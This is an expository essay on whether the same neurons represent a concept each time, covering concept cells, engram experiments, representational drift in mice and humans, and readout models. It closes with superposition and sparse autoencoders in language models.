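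It is less clear that learning the story caused the cells to fire together, because concept cells might fire together more than unresponsive neurons anyway. The researchers addressed this using 114 pairs of units that each responded to one picture. Pairs that fired together more during recall also tended to do so in deep sleep afterwards (a statistically significant correlation of 0.202). Before the patients learned the story, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.220, but it was not significant because only about half as many pairs had usable data from that period.

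Some of the right cells became active again, but their order of firing did not match the story. When a rat runs along a track, neurons in its hippocampus fire in sequence, and they often fire in the same sequence later, while it sleeps. In the patients' hippocampus, pairs of neurons did tend to fire in a consistent order during deep sleep, but this matched the order of the story in only 11 of 28 pairs.

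### Labelling the cells of a memory

Experiments on mice can test whether these returning cells affect recall. To study the *engram*, the lasting physical trace of a memory, researchers use genetic methods to label the neurons that are highly active while a mouse learns something, usually that a certain box gives electric shocks. Later they can put the mouse back in the box and count how many labelled cells become active again, or use the label to switch those cells on or off.

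*Memory engram stability and flexibility* (2024), a review, describes all three kinds of experiment. In one, amygdala neurons that were active during learning tended to be active again during recall, and mice with more of this overlap had stronger memories. In another, silencing hippocampal neurons that had been active during learning disrupted recall. In a third, researchers stimulated such neurons while the mice were in a box where nothing bad had ever happened, and the mice behaved as if they were afraid.

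Overlap can be well above chance even if most of the labelled cells stay inactive at recall. Suppose an experimenter labels 10% of the cells in a region, and 10% of the region's cells are active at recall. If those were a random selection, about 10% of the labelled cells would be active again. Finding 30% active would be three times the chance level and strong evidence that labelled cells are more likely than others to be active at recall, yet 70% of them would have stayed inactive. The correlation between overlap and memory strength also implies that overlap varied between mice, so it can't have been complete in all of them.

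Causing recall by stimulating a set of cells also does not show that natural recall needs exactly that set. In the earlier example, any 50 of the 18,000 mother cells are enough for the thought of a mother. If an experimenter labelled the 50 that happened to fire on Monday and stimulated them on Wednesday, the thought would return, but without the stimulation the brain might have used a different 50. The stimulated cells could also cause recall by activating other cells through their connections, as a partial cue does in Hopfield's network.

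Silencing is a better test, because if the cells in the pool were interchangeable, switching off Monday's 50 would make no difference, as 17,950 others could replace them. In mice, silencing the learning-active cells disrupts recall, which is good evidence against complete interchangeability, at least in the hippocampus. The cells used could still vary a good deal from one recall to the next. If each recall used a random 60% of the labelled cells along with some unlabelled ones, silencing every labelled cell would remove much of the activity each time.

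### The same neurons at different rates

Even when the same neuron fires again, it rarely fires at exactly the same rate. In an earlier study of six patients, Rey and Gori found a neuron that responded to several pictures of Jackie Chan with an average of 14.19 spikes per second and a standard deviation of 5.66. Some of this variation might have come from differences between the pictures, but the researchers could not use the firing of such neurons to distinguish pictures of the same person.

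Random spike timing could account for most of the spread. If a neuron spikes at random times with a constant average rate, the standard deviation of its spike count equals the square root of the average count. At 14.19 spikes per second, a half-second window contains 7.1 spikes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, or 5.3 spikes per second.

Rey and Gori describe the code as nearly binary, meaning that whether the neuron responds carries most of the information and how strongly it responds adds little. A later stage could then treat 10 and 18 spikes per second as the same. This supports the third premise if "the same state" means the same firing rates, but not if it means the same active neurons.

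Like the earlier recordings of concept cells, most of these studies favour reliable neurons. For example, Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues counted a unit as responsive to a clip only if its firing rose consistently in all viewings. A neuron that takes part in each viewing with a probability of 0.95 has a 74% chance of passing this test over six viewings, but at a probability of 0.5 the chance is under 2%. The neurons they followed into recall were therefore the reliable ones. The return of these neurons is still a real finding, because the researchers selected them for their behaviour during viewing, not recall, but less reliable neurons might have returned less often.

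### From perceiving to remembering

The code for a thing can also change in an orderly way between perception and memory. Libby and Buschman (2021), in *Rotational dynamics reduce interference between sensory and memory representations*, recorded from the auditory cortex of mice listening to sequences of sounds. After a sound ended, some neurons kept the same preference while others reversed theirs. This combination rotated the population's representation of the sound, so the memory of it interfered less with the sounds that followed.

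For example, two hypothetical neurons might both prefer a high sound to a low one at first, but only one keeps that preference while the other reverses it.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing the high sound | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Hearing the low sound | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Remembering the high sound | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Remembering the low sound | 2 | 10 | 12 |

During perception, the difference between the two sounds is (8, 8). In memory it is (8, −8), which is perpendicular to the first. A readout that adds the two neurons' activity can tell the sounds apart while the mouse hears them but not afterwards, because both memories give a sum of 12. A readout that subtracts neuron 2's activity from neuron 1's can tell the sounds apart only in memory. A readout of neuron 1 alone works at both times.

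This kind of rotation counts against the view that a memory is a faint copy of the original perception. But it gives little support to the third premise, because a difference between hearing and remembering doesn't imply a difference between one act of remembering and the next. If the same sound causes the same rotation every time, two memories of it after the same delay will be in the same state. The rotation also matters for the fourth premise, since a later stage that added the activity of the two neurons would lose the memory, while one that used neuron 1 would be unaffected.

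Learning can also change which neurons respond to a concept. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe an experiment in which patients learned to associate pairs of unrelated items, and neurons that had responded to one item quickly began to respond to the other. In about half of the cases, the researchers could not detect any difference in speed between the new response and the old one. The new response should have been slower if the second item had only reminded the patient of the first, so the neuron had probably begun to respond to the second item directly. The next thought of the second item would then activate a neuron that earlier thoughts of it had not.

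Under some theories of memory, every act of recall has an effect like this. In multiple trace theory, as Arruda and Quian Quiroga summarise it, each retrieval adds a new trace in the hippocampus and neocortex, so the brain accumulates several versions of the same memory. According to a later version, trace transformation theory, the hippocampus keeps the details of an event while the neocortex gradually extracts its general meaning. H.M., for example, knew he had once had a birthday party but could not recall where it was or who came.

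If these theories are right, remembering a party for the tenth time may use different neurons from remembering it the first time. But the memory may also have become vaguer or gained new associations, in which case the different neurons would again correspond to somewhat different thoughts.

### What the methods can detect

The human recordings cover very few neurons at a time. In their 2025 study, Rey and colleagues recorded an average of 35 units per session. If 0.54% of neurons respond to a typical item, a random sample of 35 would include one that responds to that item less than a fifth of the time, so researchers first search for pictures that activate the neurons they are recording. Their conclusions about a person often rest on one or two of perhaps five million responsive neurons.

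A sample like this can show that a cell returns but not that the whole state does. If each recall used a random half of the carriers, an electrode next to one carrier would detect it firing in about half of the recalls. The cell's average rate would still be well above its usual level, so it would look like one that reliably returns. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to count the recalls in which each carrier fires. Recording many carriers of the same concept at once would also let the experimenter test whether some fire more when others are silent, which would keep their total firing steady.

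Brain imaging covers the whole brain but cannot distinguish the neurons within a voxel. *The human brain reactivates context-specific past information at event boundaries* (Hahamy, Dubossarsky and Behrens, 2023) reports that people following a story reactivate representations of relevant earlier events when one event ends and another begins. This occurred in the hippocampus and in the default mode network, a group of regions that is active during memory and imagination. This is good evidence that a recognisable large-scale pattern returns, but not that the same neurons produce it.

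This method is especially difficult to use in the hippocampus, because neighbouring neurons there usually respond to unrelated things. Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that imaging therefore cannot detect a concept cell's response.

Imaging can also make stable neurons look changeable. Many imaging studies have found that activity in the human hippocampus depends on context, which seems to conflict with recordings in which neurons responded similarly to the same person in different stories. Rey and colleagues suggest that activity in a voxel changes because the same neurons for the person are active alongside neurons for different places. If they are right, a change in the image is no better than a lack of change as evidence of whether the neurons for the person have changed.

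## How the neurons that carry a memory or skill change over days

The patients who remembered the same person in two stories produced very similar patterns of activity both times, but the two recalls took place in one session. Experiments on mice have followed neurons for weeks. In several brain areas, the set of neurons that responds to a familiar place, task or smell gradually changes while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Researchers call this *representational drift*.

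Drift is change in a neuron's activity that accumulates over time. A neuron that fires strongly on Tuesday, weakly on Wednesday and strongly again on Thursday is noisy but hasn't drifted. To tell drift from noise, experimenters need to follow the same neurons over many sessions. Most use calcium imaging, in which a microscope films hundreds of neurons containing a fluorescent protein that brightens when they fire. The experimenters find each neuron again the next week by its position and shape.

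### Place cells that come and go

The hippocampus contains *place cells*, each of which fires when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. In 2013 Ziv and colleagues reported imaging these cells over 30 days. According to *Place Cells in Head-Fixed Mice Navigating a Floating Real-World Environment*, they found that the further apart two sessions were, the less likely a cell active in one was to be active in the other, and that the same was true of place cells in particular.

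In a shorter experiment from the same paper, mice moved around a circular track in several sessions over 8 days. In each session, about a quarter of the 803 imaged cells were place cells, and their fields covered the whole track. But only 4% of the 803 were place cells in every session. The chance that a place cell would still be one in a later session did not fall with time during those 8 days, so some of this turnover may have been fluctuation instead of drift.

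Whether a readout with fixed weights keeps working over days depends largely on whether returning cells keep their place fields. In *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory*, only about 7% of cells were active on every day of the experiment, but cells that were place cells on more than one day usually had their fields in the same location. This resembles the pool of interchangeable grandmother cells. A fixed readout could still find the animal's position, because the absent cells add nothing and the active ones still indicate the right place. In the circular-track experiment, many of the returning cells had fields in new locations, so a fixed readout would put the animal in the wrong place.

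Firing rates can also change while the place fields stay where they are. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes an experiment by Mankin and colleagues, who recorded place cells during eight visits to the same box over about two days. The firing rates grew steadily less like those of the first visit, but the example cells kept firing in the same locations.

Over longer periods, most cells in these experiments change their firing rates or place fields. According to *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, two maps of the same environment made at different times can differ, by some measures, as much as maps of two different environments. A minority of cells can still keep their place preferences for months.

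### A familiar maze and a familiar smell

In 2017 Driscoll and colleagues reported similar changes in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that mice use to navigate by sight. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment and reanalyses its data. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze 4.5 metres long, where a pattern on the walls at the start showed whether to turn left or right at the end. They had trained for 4 to 8 weeks before the recordings began.

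On any one day, different neurons fired at different points in the maze, and together they covered it. Weeks later, the same neurons no longer fired in their original sequence, but the researchers could always find another set that covered the maze. Of the neurons with a strong preference for one location, 60% changed that preference within two weeks and 80% within 30 days.

This is a large change, but it is slow compared with the time between two ordinary thoughts. If every neuron had the same chance of changing each day, 60% in two weeks would mean about 6% a day, or about 12% between Monday and Wednesday. Drift at this speed could replace most of the neurons that carry a thought within a month, but it would not explain a complete change between two recalls in the same week.

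Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, used electrodes to follow single neurons for weeks in the mouse piriform cortex, which researchers think identifies smells. The neurons' activity distinguished between smells at any given time, but a linear classifier trained on the first day's recordings did little better than chance after 32 days.

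Drift in this area was slower for smells that the mice met often, and *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) reports that its rate depended little on the smells' chemistry. If concepts behaved the same way, the neurons that represent a grandmother you think about daily would change more slowly than those that represent a teacher you rarely think about. But experience may affect drift differently in other brain areas. The review *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) describes one group's finding that repeated visits to an environment made its representation in the hippocampus drift faster.

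### Stripes, films and a year of photographs

Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, showed mice two kinds of picture, moving stripes and a 30-second film of natural scenes, once a week for 5 to 7 weeks. They measured drift with an index that compares how well a neuron's responses match within a session (the correlation W) and between sessions (the correlation B):

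drift index = (W − B) / (W + B)

For example, a neuron with a correlation of 0.6 within sessions and 0.2 between them has an index of 0.5. A neuron that is equally unreliable within and between sessions has an index of 0, so noise alone does not count as drift.

Responses to the stripes were stable. After 4 to 6 weeks, 96% of the neurons with a preferred angle still preferred the same angle or an adjacent one among the twelve tested. Responses to the film drifted, with individual peaks of activity appearing and disappearing. Even a single neuron that responded to both could keep a stable response to the stripes while its response to the film drifted. The difference in stability between the two responses was small or absent in three of the twelve mice.

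Researchers have also found evidence of drift in people. Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, analysed the first 30 brain-scanning sessions from each of eight people, who had each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over about a year. Nobody saw the same photograph more than three times, so the researchers couldn't simply compare repeated responses. They built a model that predicted each voxel's response from the stripes and edges in a photograph, fitted it to one session, and tested it on the others.

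Predictions became less accurate as the number of sessions in between increased, but only on a measure that penalises errors in the average level. If a model predicts responses of 1, 2 and 3 and the real ones are 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is too low by 4. The correlations in the human data did not decline, and most of the drift disappeared when Roth and Merriam subtracted each voxel's average response for the session, so the voxels' baseline had changed but they still preferred the same pictures.

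A later stage could easily correct for this kind of change. If b is the list of baseline changes, the population's response to a photograph goes from h to h + b, and a weighted sum of it goes from w · h to w · h + w · b. The extra term, w · b, is the same for every photograph, so the later stage would only have to move its threshold by that amount. Roth and Merriam also used their model to simulate responses to 100 photographs and found that the similarities between the responses did not drift across sessions.

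In mice, these similarities are less well preserved. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Representational drift under spontaneous activity*, reanalysed recordings from mouse visual cortex in which nearly half of the neurons active for a given stimulus changed between sessions. The correlation between similarity tables from different sessions was about 0.4 and changed little with the time between sessions, which suggests that the similarities vary within limits instead of drifting steadily.

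The human result is weak evidence about individual neurons, because each voxel combines hundreds of thousands of them. The baseline could also have shifted because people became less alert as they got used to the scanner, and the eye tracking was not good enough to rule out changes in where they looked. The study also concerns the first stage of visual processing, which is far removed from representing a concept such as a person.

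### One set of weights for two weeks

If drift stayed in the null space, it would never affect the readout. Rule and colleagues used the maze recordings to test whether it did. For each day, they found the weights that best predicted the mouse's position, speed and heading from the activity of its parietal neurons. The average error for position was 47 centimetres, compared with about 1.5 metres by chance.

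About ten well-chosen neurons were enough to do this well on a given day, but which ten soon changed. No more than 1% of the neurons stayed in the top tenth of contributors throughout.

A readout fitted to one day became less accurate on other days, and the error grew with the number of days in between. A different fixed readout might still work, because many sets of weights do about equally well on a single day, and the fitting procedure may choose one that depends on neurons about to change. The researchers therefore looked for one set of weights that worked on all the days. For each of four mice, they used 7 to 10 sessions spread over 7 to 15 days, and only the 101 to 146 neurons they could identify in every session.

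In all four mice, the shared weights recovered useful information about the task, but they were significantly less accurate than weights fitted to each day separately. Still, they did much better than they would have if the activity had drifted at random. Rule and colleagues simulated random drift that made the single-day weights lose accuracy at the same rate as the real drift did. The shared weights lost accuracy faster in the simulation than in the mice.

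They then compared the direction of the drift with the directions in which activity changes between positions in the maze, and with those in which it varies between runs at the same position. The variation between runs is closer to activity that makes no difference. They scored the overlap with each set so that 0 was the average for random directions and 1 was a perfect match with the direction in which activity varied most.

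| Overlap of the drift with | Average score | Range across mice |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs at the same position | 0.36 | 0.29–0.43 |
| Changes that distinguish positions | 0.15 | 0.11–0.24 |

Random drift would rarely have given a score above 0.10 for position. The drift therefore mostly followed variation that was already present between runs, but some of it changed the activity that distinguishes positions. These scores are not percentages, so they don't show what share of the drift was in the null space. Rule and colleagues conclude that enough of the drift was outside the null space that any readout with fixed weights would eventually fail.

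The drift overlapped with position coding more than random drift would, yet it did less damage to a shared readout. This may be because the drift used few dimensions, so a readout could rely more on the others. In three of the four mice, simulated drift confined to between 14 and 26 dimensions matched the real results.

### Keeping up with small corrections

A readout that would eventually fail with fixed weights might keep working if its weights are continually adjusted. When Rule and colleagues allowed the weights to change by roughly 12–25% between sessions, the readout became nearly as accurate as one fitted separately to each day.

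They also tested a simple learning rule that a synapse could plausibly follow, because it requires only the neuron's activity, the current weight and the error in the output. If x is the correct value and η is a small learning rate, the change in the weights is:

Δw = η(x − w · h)h

Suppose two neurons have the state (10, 0), the weights are (1, 0) and the correct output is 10. The activity then drifts to (8, 4), and the output falls to 8. With a learning rate of 0.01, the error of 2 changes the weights by 0.01 × 2 × (8, 4) = (0.16, 0.08). The new weights, (1.16, 0.08), give an output of 9.6. If the drift and the weight changes continued in small steps, the second neuron could eventually provide the whole signal while the output stayed close to 10.

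With this rule, weights that changed by about 10% a day performed about as well as weights fitted to all the days together. Keeping up with the simulated random drift would have required changes of 93% a day. Larger populations need smaller changes. When the researchers combined neurons from different mice into an artificial population of 1,238, the necessary change fell below 4% a day.

If these daily corrections each changed the weights by 10% in a random direction, the total change after n days would be about 10% × √n. After 100 days it would be as large as the weights themselves, and the readout could be a substantially different weighted sum.

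The rule also needs the correct answer as an input. In the analysis, the researchers supplied the mouse's true position. They suggest that a brain could instead use mismatches between its representations and the outside world, or between the predictions of different brain areas. A mouse in a maze can check its position against the walls, but someone thinking about an absent grandmother has nothing in view to check the thought against, so any correction during the thought would have to come from other parts of the brain.

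Redundancy could help keep neurons' preferences stable. Two neurons are redundant if either one alone gives the same information. Heiney, Józsa and colleagues (2026), in *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, found that neurons that are more redundant with the rest of the population tend to keep their preferences longer. They analysed 617 neurons from the maze experiment and 1,053 from Marks and Goard's recordings. In most of their comparisons, redundancy predicted stability better than the strength of a neuron's preference did. They suggest that connections between redundant neurons let them correct one another, but the result is only a correlation.

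### Why sudden jumps are easier to follow

*Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) examines a readout that is not given the correct answer after the first day. It must use the neurons' activity alone to detect which of them have changed.

In the simulation, each neuron responds most to stimuli in a certain direction, and neurons with similar preferences tend to fire together. If a neuron that used to fire with the "north" neurons starts to fire with the "east" neurons, its preference has probably changed. The readout needs a record of the earlier preferences to detect such changes. If every preference turned by the same angle, the correlations between neurons would stay the same, and the readout could not detect the turn from the activity alone.

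Micou and O'Leary compared two kinds of drift. In one, every neuron's preference moved slightly each day. In the other, most neurons kept their preferences while a few switched to completely new ones. Micou and O'Leary set the rates of drift so that both kinds would make a fixed readout useless after the same number of days.

The jumps were easier to follow than small shifts, which look much like noise, because a neuron that jumps starts firing with an entirely different group. The readout can set aside the neurons that jumped and infer their new preferences from their correlations with the unchanged ones. More neurons also help, because the number of pairs the readout can compare grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons. A hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs, and two hundred form 19,900.

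The researchers then looked for jumps in real recordings. They attributed about 74% of the changes in the maze data to sudden jumps, and about 58% of those in Marks and Goard's visual data, where drift was slower. This fits their prediction that fast drift should involve more jumps. But each estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, the difference between them was not statistically significant, and the two experiments used different tasks. They describe their readout as a best case for what a brain could do, and don't claim that anyone has found it in a brain.

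### Drift with the same synapses

*Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (Haimerl and Machens, 2025) proposes a model in which the readout does not have to adjust, whereas all the solutions above assume that it does. In this model, each neuron's *excitability* (how much input it needs before it fires) changes while every connection stays the same.

In the model, neurons with similar preferences inhibit one another. Suppose one of them becomes less excitable:

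1. It fires less, so its neighbours receive less inhibition.
2. The neighbours fire more, especially for stimuli that the quieter neuron used to handle.
3. Their preferences appear to shift towards those stimuli.
4. Their extra activity replaces most of what the readout has lost.

An experimenter would see one neuron gradually stop responding and several others change their preferences. Haimerl and Machens ran a version with 2,592 neurons that represented small images. They varied the neurons' excitability from one simulated day to the next. Preferences drifted about as much as they do in mouse visual cortex, but a readout with fixed weights reconstructed the images equally well throughout.

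The researchers fitted decoders to the first day's activity in 5% of the neurons, since real experiments also record only a sample. These decoders still became less accurate on later days. But an experimenter's decoder can become less accurate even if the brain's own readout still works. Suppose a downstream neuron adds the activity of neurons A and B. In one week A's activity is 10 and B's is 0, and in the next week A's is 0 and B's is 10. The downstream neuron's input is 10 in both weeks, but an experimenter who records only A will see the activity fall to 0.

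This could explain part of what Rule and colleagues found, because their analysis of shared weights used fewer than 150 neurons from each mouse. In Haimerl and Machens's simulations, a decoder trained on many days recovered much of the lost accuracy. In the mice, shared weights still performed clearly worse than daily weights, but the shared weights covered only one or two weeks.

The two explanations make different predictions. Changes in excitability can shift a neuron's preference only by a limited amount, because its connections stay the same, whereas changes in synapses could eventually reverse it. Haimerl and Machens point to recordings from monkey motor cortex in which the shifts were limited, as their model predicts. The jumps in the maze data may be harder for the model to explain, depending on how far the preferred locations moved.

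### Stable codes and apparent drift

Some neurons hardly drift. The review by van der Veldt and colleagues cites bats whose neurons had exceptionally stable place preferences when the bats flew along fixed routes, and monkeys whose face-selective neurons kept their preferences for months. In zebra finches, the neurons that control song change little during polished performances but can drift when the bird practises alone or after it sleeps. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that responses to smells stayed relatively stable over months in the olfactory bulb, which sends input to the piriform cortex.

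Drift is generally fastest in the hippocampus and slower in areas close to the senses or the muscles, according to the review. It describes cortical representations of long-term knowledge as relatively stable, citing the monkeys' face cells. If human concepts depend mainly on the neocortex, as the case of H.M. suggests, fast drift in a mouse's hippocampus may be a poor guide to how stable those concepts are.

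The bat results also suggest that apparent drift in other studies may reflect changes in behavior. Haimerl and Machens cite recordings from freely flying bats in which small, systematic changes in the flight path fully accounted for apparent drift in the hippocampus. They also cite Sadeh and Clopath, who made a similar argument in 2022 about recordings from mouse visual cortex. A mouse that runs differently, looks elsewhere or becomes less alert may have different neural activity because its experience is different. Similarly, neural activity may differ between thinking of your grandmother in her kitchen and thinking of her in her garden because the thoughts themselves differ.

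Changes in behavior are unlikely to explain all the results. In the maze experiment, performance and movement stayed roughly stable, although one mouse slowed slightly and nobody can measure everything an animal does. Marks and Goard found that eye movements could not account for the drift in their mice.

Recording errors could also look like drift, for example if the microscope moves slightly and a neuron goes out of focus. The neurons that responded to both stripes and film are good evidence against this, because losing track of a neuron should affect both responses. Electrodes may instead make a population look more stable than it is because, as Marks and Goard note, they tend to pick up neurons that fire a lot. This may be why older electrode recordings found stable place cells while later imaging found many unstable ones, a contrast that *Distinct place cell dynamics in CA1 and CA3 encode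 experience in new environments* describes.

### When the old neurons get new jobs

The maze and smell experiments are good evidence for the third premise, at least in mice, because they show that a brain can keep performing a learned task while many of the neurons that carry the relevant information change. Nobody has shown this for a human concept. The concept cells that Niediek and colleagues followed kept their preferences for at least a day, but about 94% of them would do so even with a turnover of 6% a day. Testing for drift like that in the maze experiments would require recording the same concept cells over weeks.

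The evidence is less favourable to the idea that a concept is one fixed statistic. If the weights have to change as the neurons change, the later stage calculates a different weighted sum in June than it did in January. The fourth premise, that later stages respond only to the value, could hold on each day even if no single statistic persists. Haimerl and Machens's model would avoid this problem, if brains work that way.

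Much depends on what the old carriers do next. Suppose the thought of your grandmother activates neuron 1 in January and neuron 2 in June. If neuron 1 simply falls silent, the sum of the two neurons is 10 in both months, and that sum could be the concept. But neuron 1 might start to respond to her neighbour instead:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother in January | 10 | 0 |
| Grandmother in June | 0 | 10 |
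| Neighbour in June | 10 | 0 |

In this case no fixed readout of these two neurons can work, linear or otherwise, because the state for your grandmother in January is identical to the state for her neighbour in June. A readout that changed its weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1) would identify your grandmother correctly in both months. The concept would then depend on both the population state and the readout's weights at the time. A localist could not place it in a fixed set of connections, because their strengths would have changed.

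## Neurons, directions and features in AI models

In the example of your grandmother and her neighbour, no fixed readout could work because what neuron 1 represented had changed. A language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, normally avoids this problem because its weights don't change after training. Researchers can also record all of its neurons at once. If a concept has a definite place in any network, it should be easier to find in a language model than in a brain.

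AI models seldom represent a concept with a single neuron. Some neurons in image-recognition networks respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but according to *Toy Models of Superposition*, such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This could happen because the network represents each concept as its own pattern of activity across several neurons, or because it represents more concepts than it has neurons.

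### A local code along tilted axes

If two neurons represent your grandmother as (1, 0) and a bicycle as (0, 1), the code is local. Rotating both states by about 37 degrees changes grandmother to (0.8, 0.6) and bicycle to (−0.6, 0.8). Each neuron now takes part in representing both items, as in a distributed code. But the code is still local along the rotated axes. If h₁ and h₂ are the two neurons' activations, the readout 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ equals 1 for grandmother and 0 for bicycle, and −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ does the reverse.

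Researchers who study AI models often describe a *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents, as a direction of this kind in *activation space*, which has one axis for each neuron. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the state is

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The claim that networks represent features this way is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, if grandmother and bicycle are both present, the state is (0.2, 1.4). Neuron 1 has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2, although grandmother is as strongly present as before and her readout is still 1. Neuron states can therefore differ when the same concept occurs alongside different concepts, but the concept contributes the same amount to each neuron every time. This fits the modest version of the argument's conclusion and counts against the stronger one.

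Olah calls a rotated local code a trivial kind of distributed representation, because rotation doesn't change the geometry. The rotation would still matter to an experimenter with electrodes, who would find only neurons with mixed responses. In some parts of a model, no set of axes is special. Someone could rotate all the vectors that represent words at a model's input and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and the model would behave exactly as before. The neurons' own axes become special only where the network does something to each neuron separately, such as applying a threshold.

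The claim that each concept has its own direction is easy to satisfy when there are few concepts, because a readout can fit almost any labels, as it did with the coin tosses. It is harder to satisfy when there are more features than neurons, or when the claim includes a prediction that the network uses the direction.

### Composition and superposition

Olah contrasts two strategies in Thorpe's codes that, unlike rotation, reduce the number of neurons a network needs. With *composition*, a network represents a green square by combining separate features for green and square. With *superposition*, it stores more features than it has neurons.

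These strategies must share a limited number of patterns. Ten on-off neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so ten neurons can represent only ten features. If only one item is ever present at a time, the same neurons can represent 1,024 items, but they have no patterns left for combinations.

Most real features can occur together but rarely do. If at most two of twenty features are ever present at once, there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 possible combinations, and ten neurons have more than enough patterns to represent them. The remaining difficulty is recovering the features from those patterns, which requires more than a weighted sum.

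### Three features in two neurons

The simplest way to store three equally important features in two neurons is to point their directions 120 degrees apart:

- grandmother: (1, 0)
- bicycle: (−0.5, 0.87)
- bread: (−0.5, −0.87)

Multiplying any two of these directions entry by entry and adding the results gives their overlap, which is −0.5. A later neuron reads a feature by using that feature's direction as its weights and replacing any negative total with zero.

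| Present | Population state | Totals for grandmother, bicycle, bread | After the threshold at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Grandmother and bicycle | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the threshold removes all the interference. When two are present, each appears at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only if features are rare. If each feature is independently present in 5% of inputs, about 95% of the inputs that contain any feature contain just one. That share falls to 43% if each is present in half of all inputs.

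Neuron 1 responds to all three features, positively to one and negatively to the other two. No rotation can remove this kind of mixing, because two neurons have only two perpendicular axes, too few for each of the three features to have its own.

*Toy Models* describes small networks that learned such arrangements when trained to reconstruct more features than they had neurons. With five features and two neurons, a network kept only the two most important features if all five were usually present. If each was present 5% of the time and all were equally important, the network stored all five as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by +0.31, which a threshold at zero doesn't remove, so the network also learned a slightly higher threshold. According to the paper, it is unclear how much of this applies to real models.

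A larger population can represent far more features than it has neurons. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) split the linear hypothesis into the claim that features add up as directions and the claim that a linear readout can recover each of them. They proved that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even if both claims are true, although requiring a linear readout increases the number of neurons needed.

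### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

If a model stores features in superposition, researchers have to work out the directions from the population states alone. They usually do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network trained on the model's activity.

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the state h at one layer for each token (a word or part of a word).
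2. An encoder computes many weighted sums of h and sets most of the results to zero. The outputs, called *latents*, usually outnumber the entries of h: z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where σ is the thresholding step.
3. A decoder multiplies each active latent by a direction of its own and adds the results to reconstruct the state: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.
4. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z). The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) is larger when more latents are active, and λ sets how much that matters. Some versions drop this penalty and simply keep the k largest latents.
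5. Researchers, or another language model, look at the texts that activate each latent and try to describe what they have in common.

The method assumes that each state is a sum of a few directions. It also assumes that a concept's direction is fixed, because the decoder has one direction for each latent and can only change its size. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that different patterns can represent the same concept. If "grandmother" had one direction in recipes and another in obituaries, an autoencoder couldn't represent it as one feature. It would probably learn two latents, and a researcher might label them "grandmother in recipes" and "grandmother in obituaries" without suspecting that they represent the same concept.

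If two features always occur together, reconstruction can't reliably distinguish them without further assumptions, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning. The sparsity penalty can also join features that the model keeps apart. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine, one for each coloured shape, so that only one is active at a time. The penalty favours the nine, so the autoencoder may make a semi-local code look local.

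### Directions that change what the model does

As with brain recordings, an experimenter can decode a concept from a direction that the network doesn't use. Changing the activity along that direction and checking the output gives better evidence of whether the network uses it.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, did this for the time of day in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 times and seven days. Differences between hours accounted for 99% of the variance along the direction in which the model's states varied most. This direction was nearly perpendicular, at 88 degrees, to the plane in which the states for the seven days differed.

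They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". At the word "Wednesday", they moved the state in the direction that separates late times from early ones, leaving out the part of that direction that lies in the weekday plane. The predicted hour shifted by one to two hours. Moving the state the same distance towards a neighbouring day hardly affected it. This is good evidence that the model uses a direction for time that is separate from its representation of the day.

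Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied a larger number of features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same activity from GPT-2, an older language model. Each had 16,384 latents, and they differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights. The researchers counted a feature as returning if another autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, meaning the two directions were about 45 degrees apart or less. Random directions would be nearly perpendicular. On average, a feature from one run returned in about 75% of the others. Most features returned in nearly all runs or in almost none.

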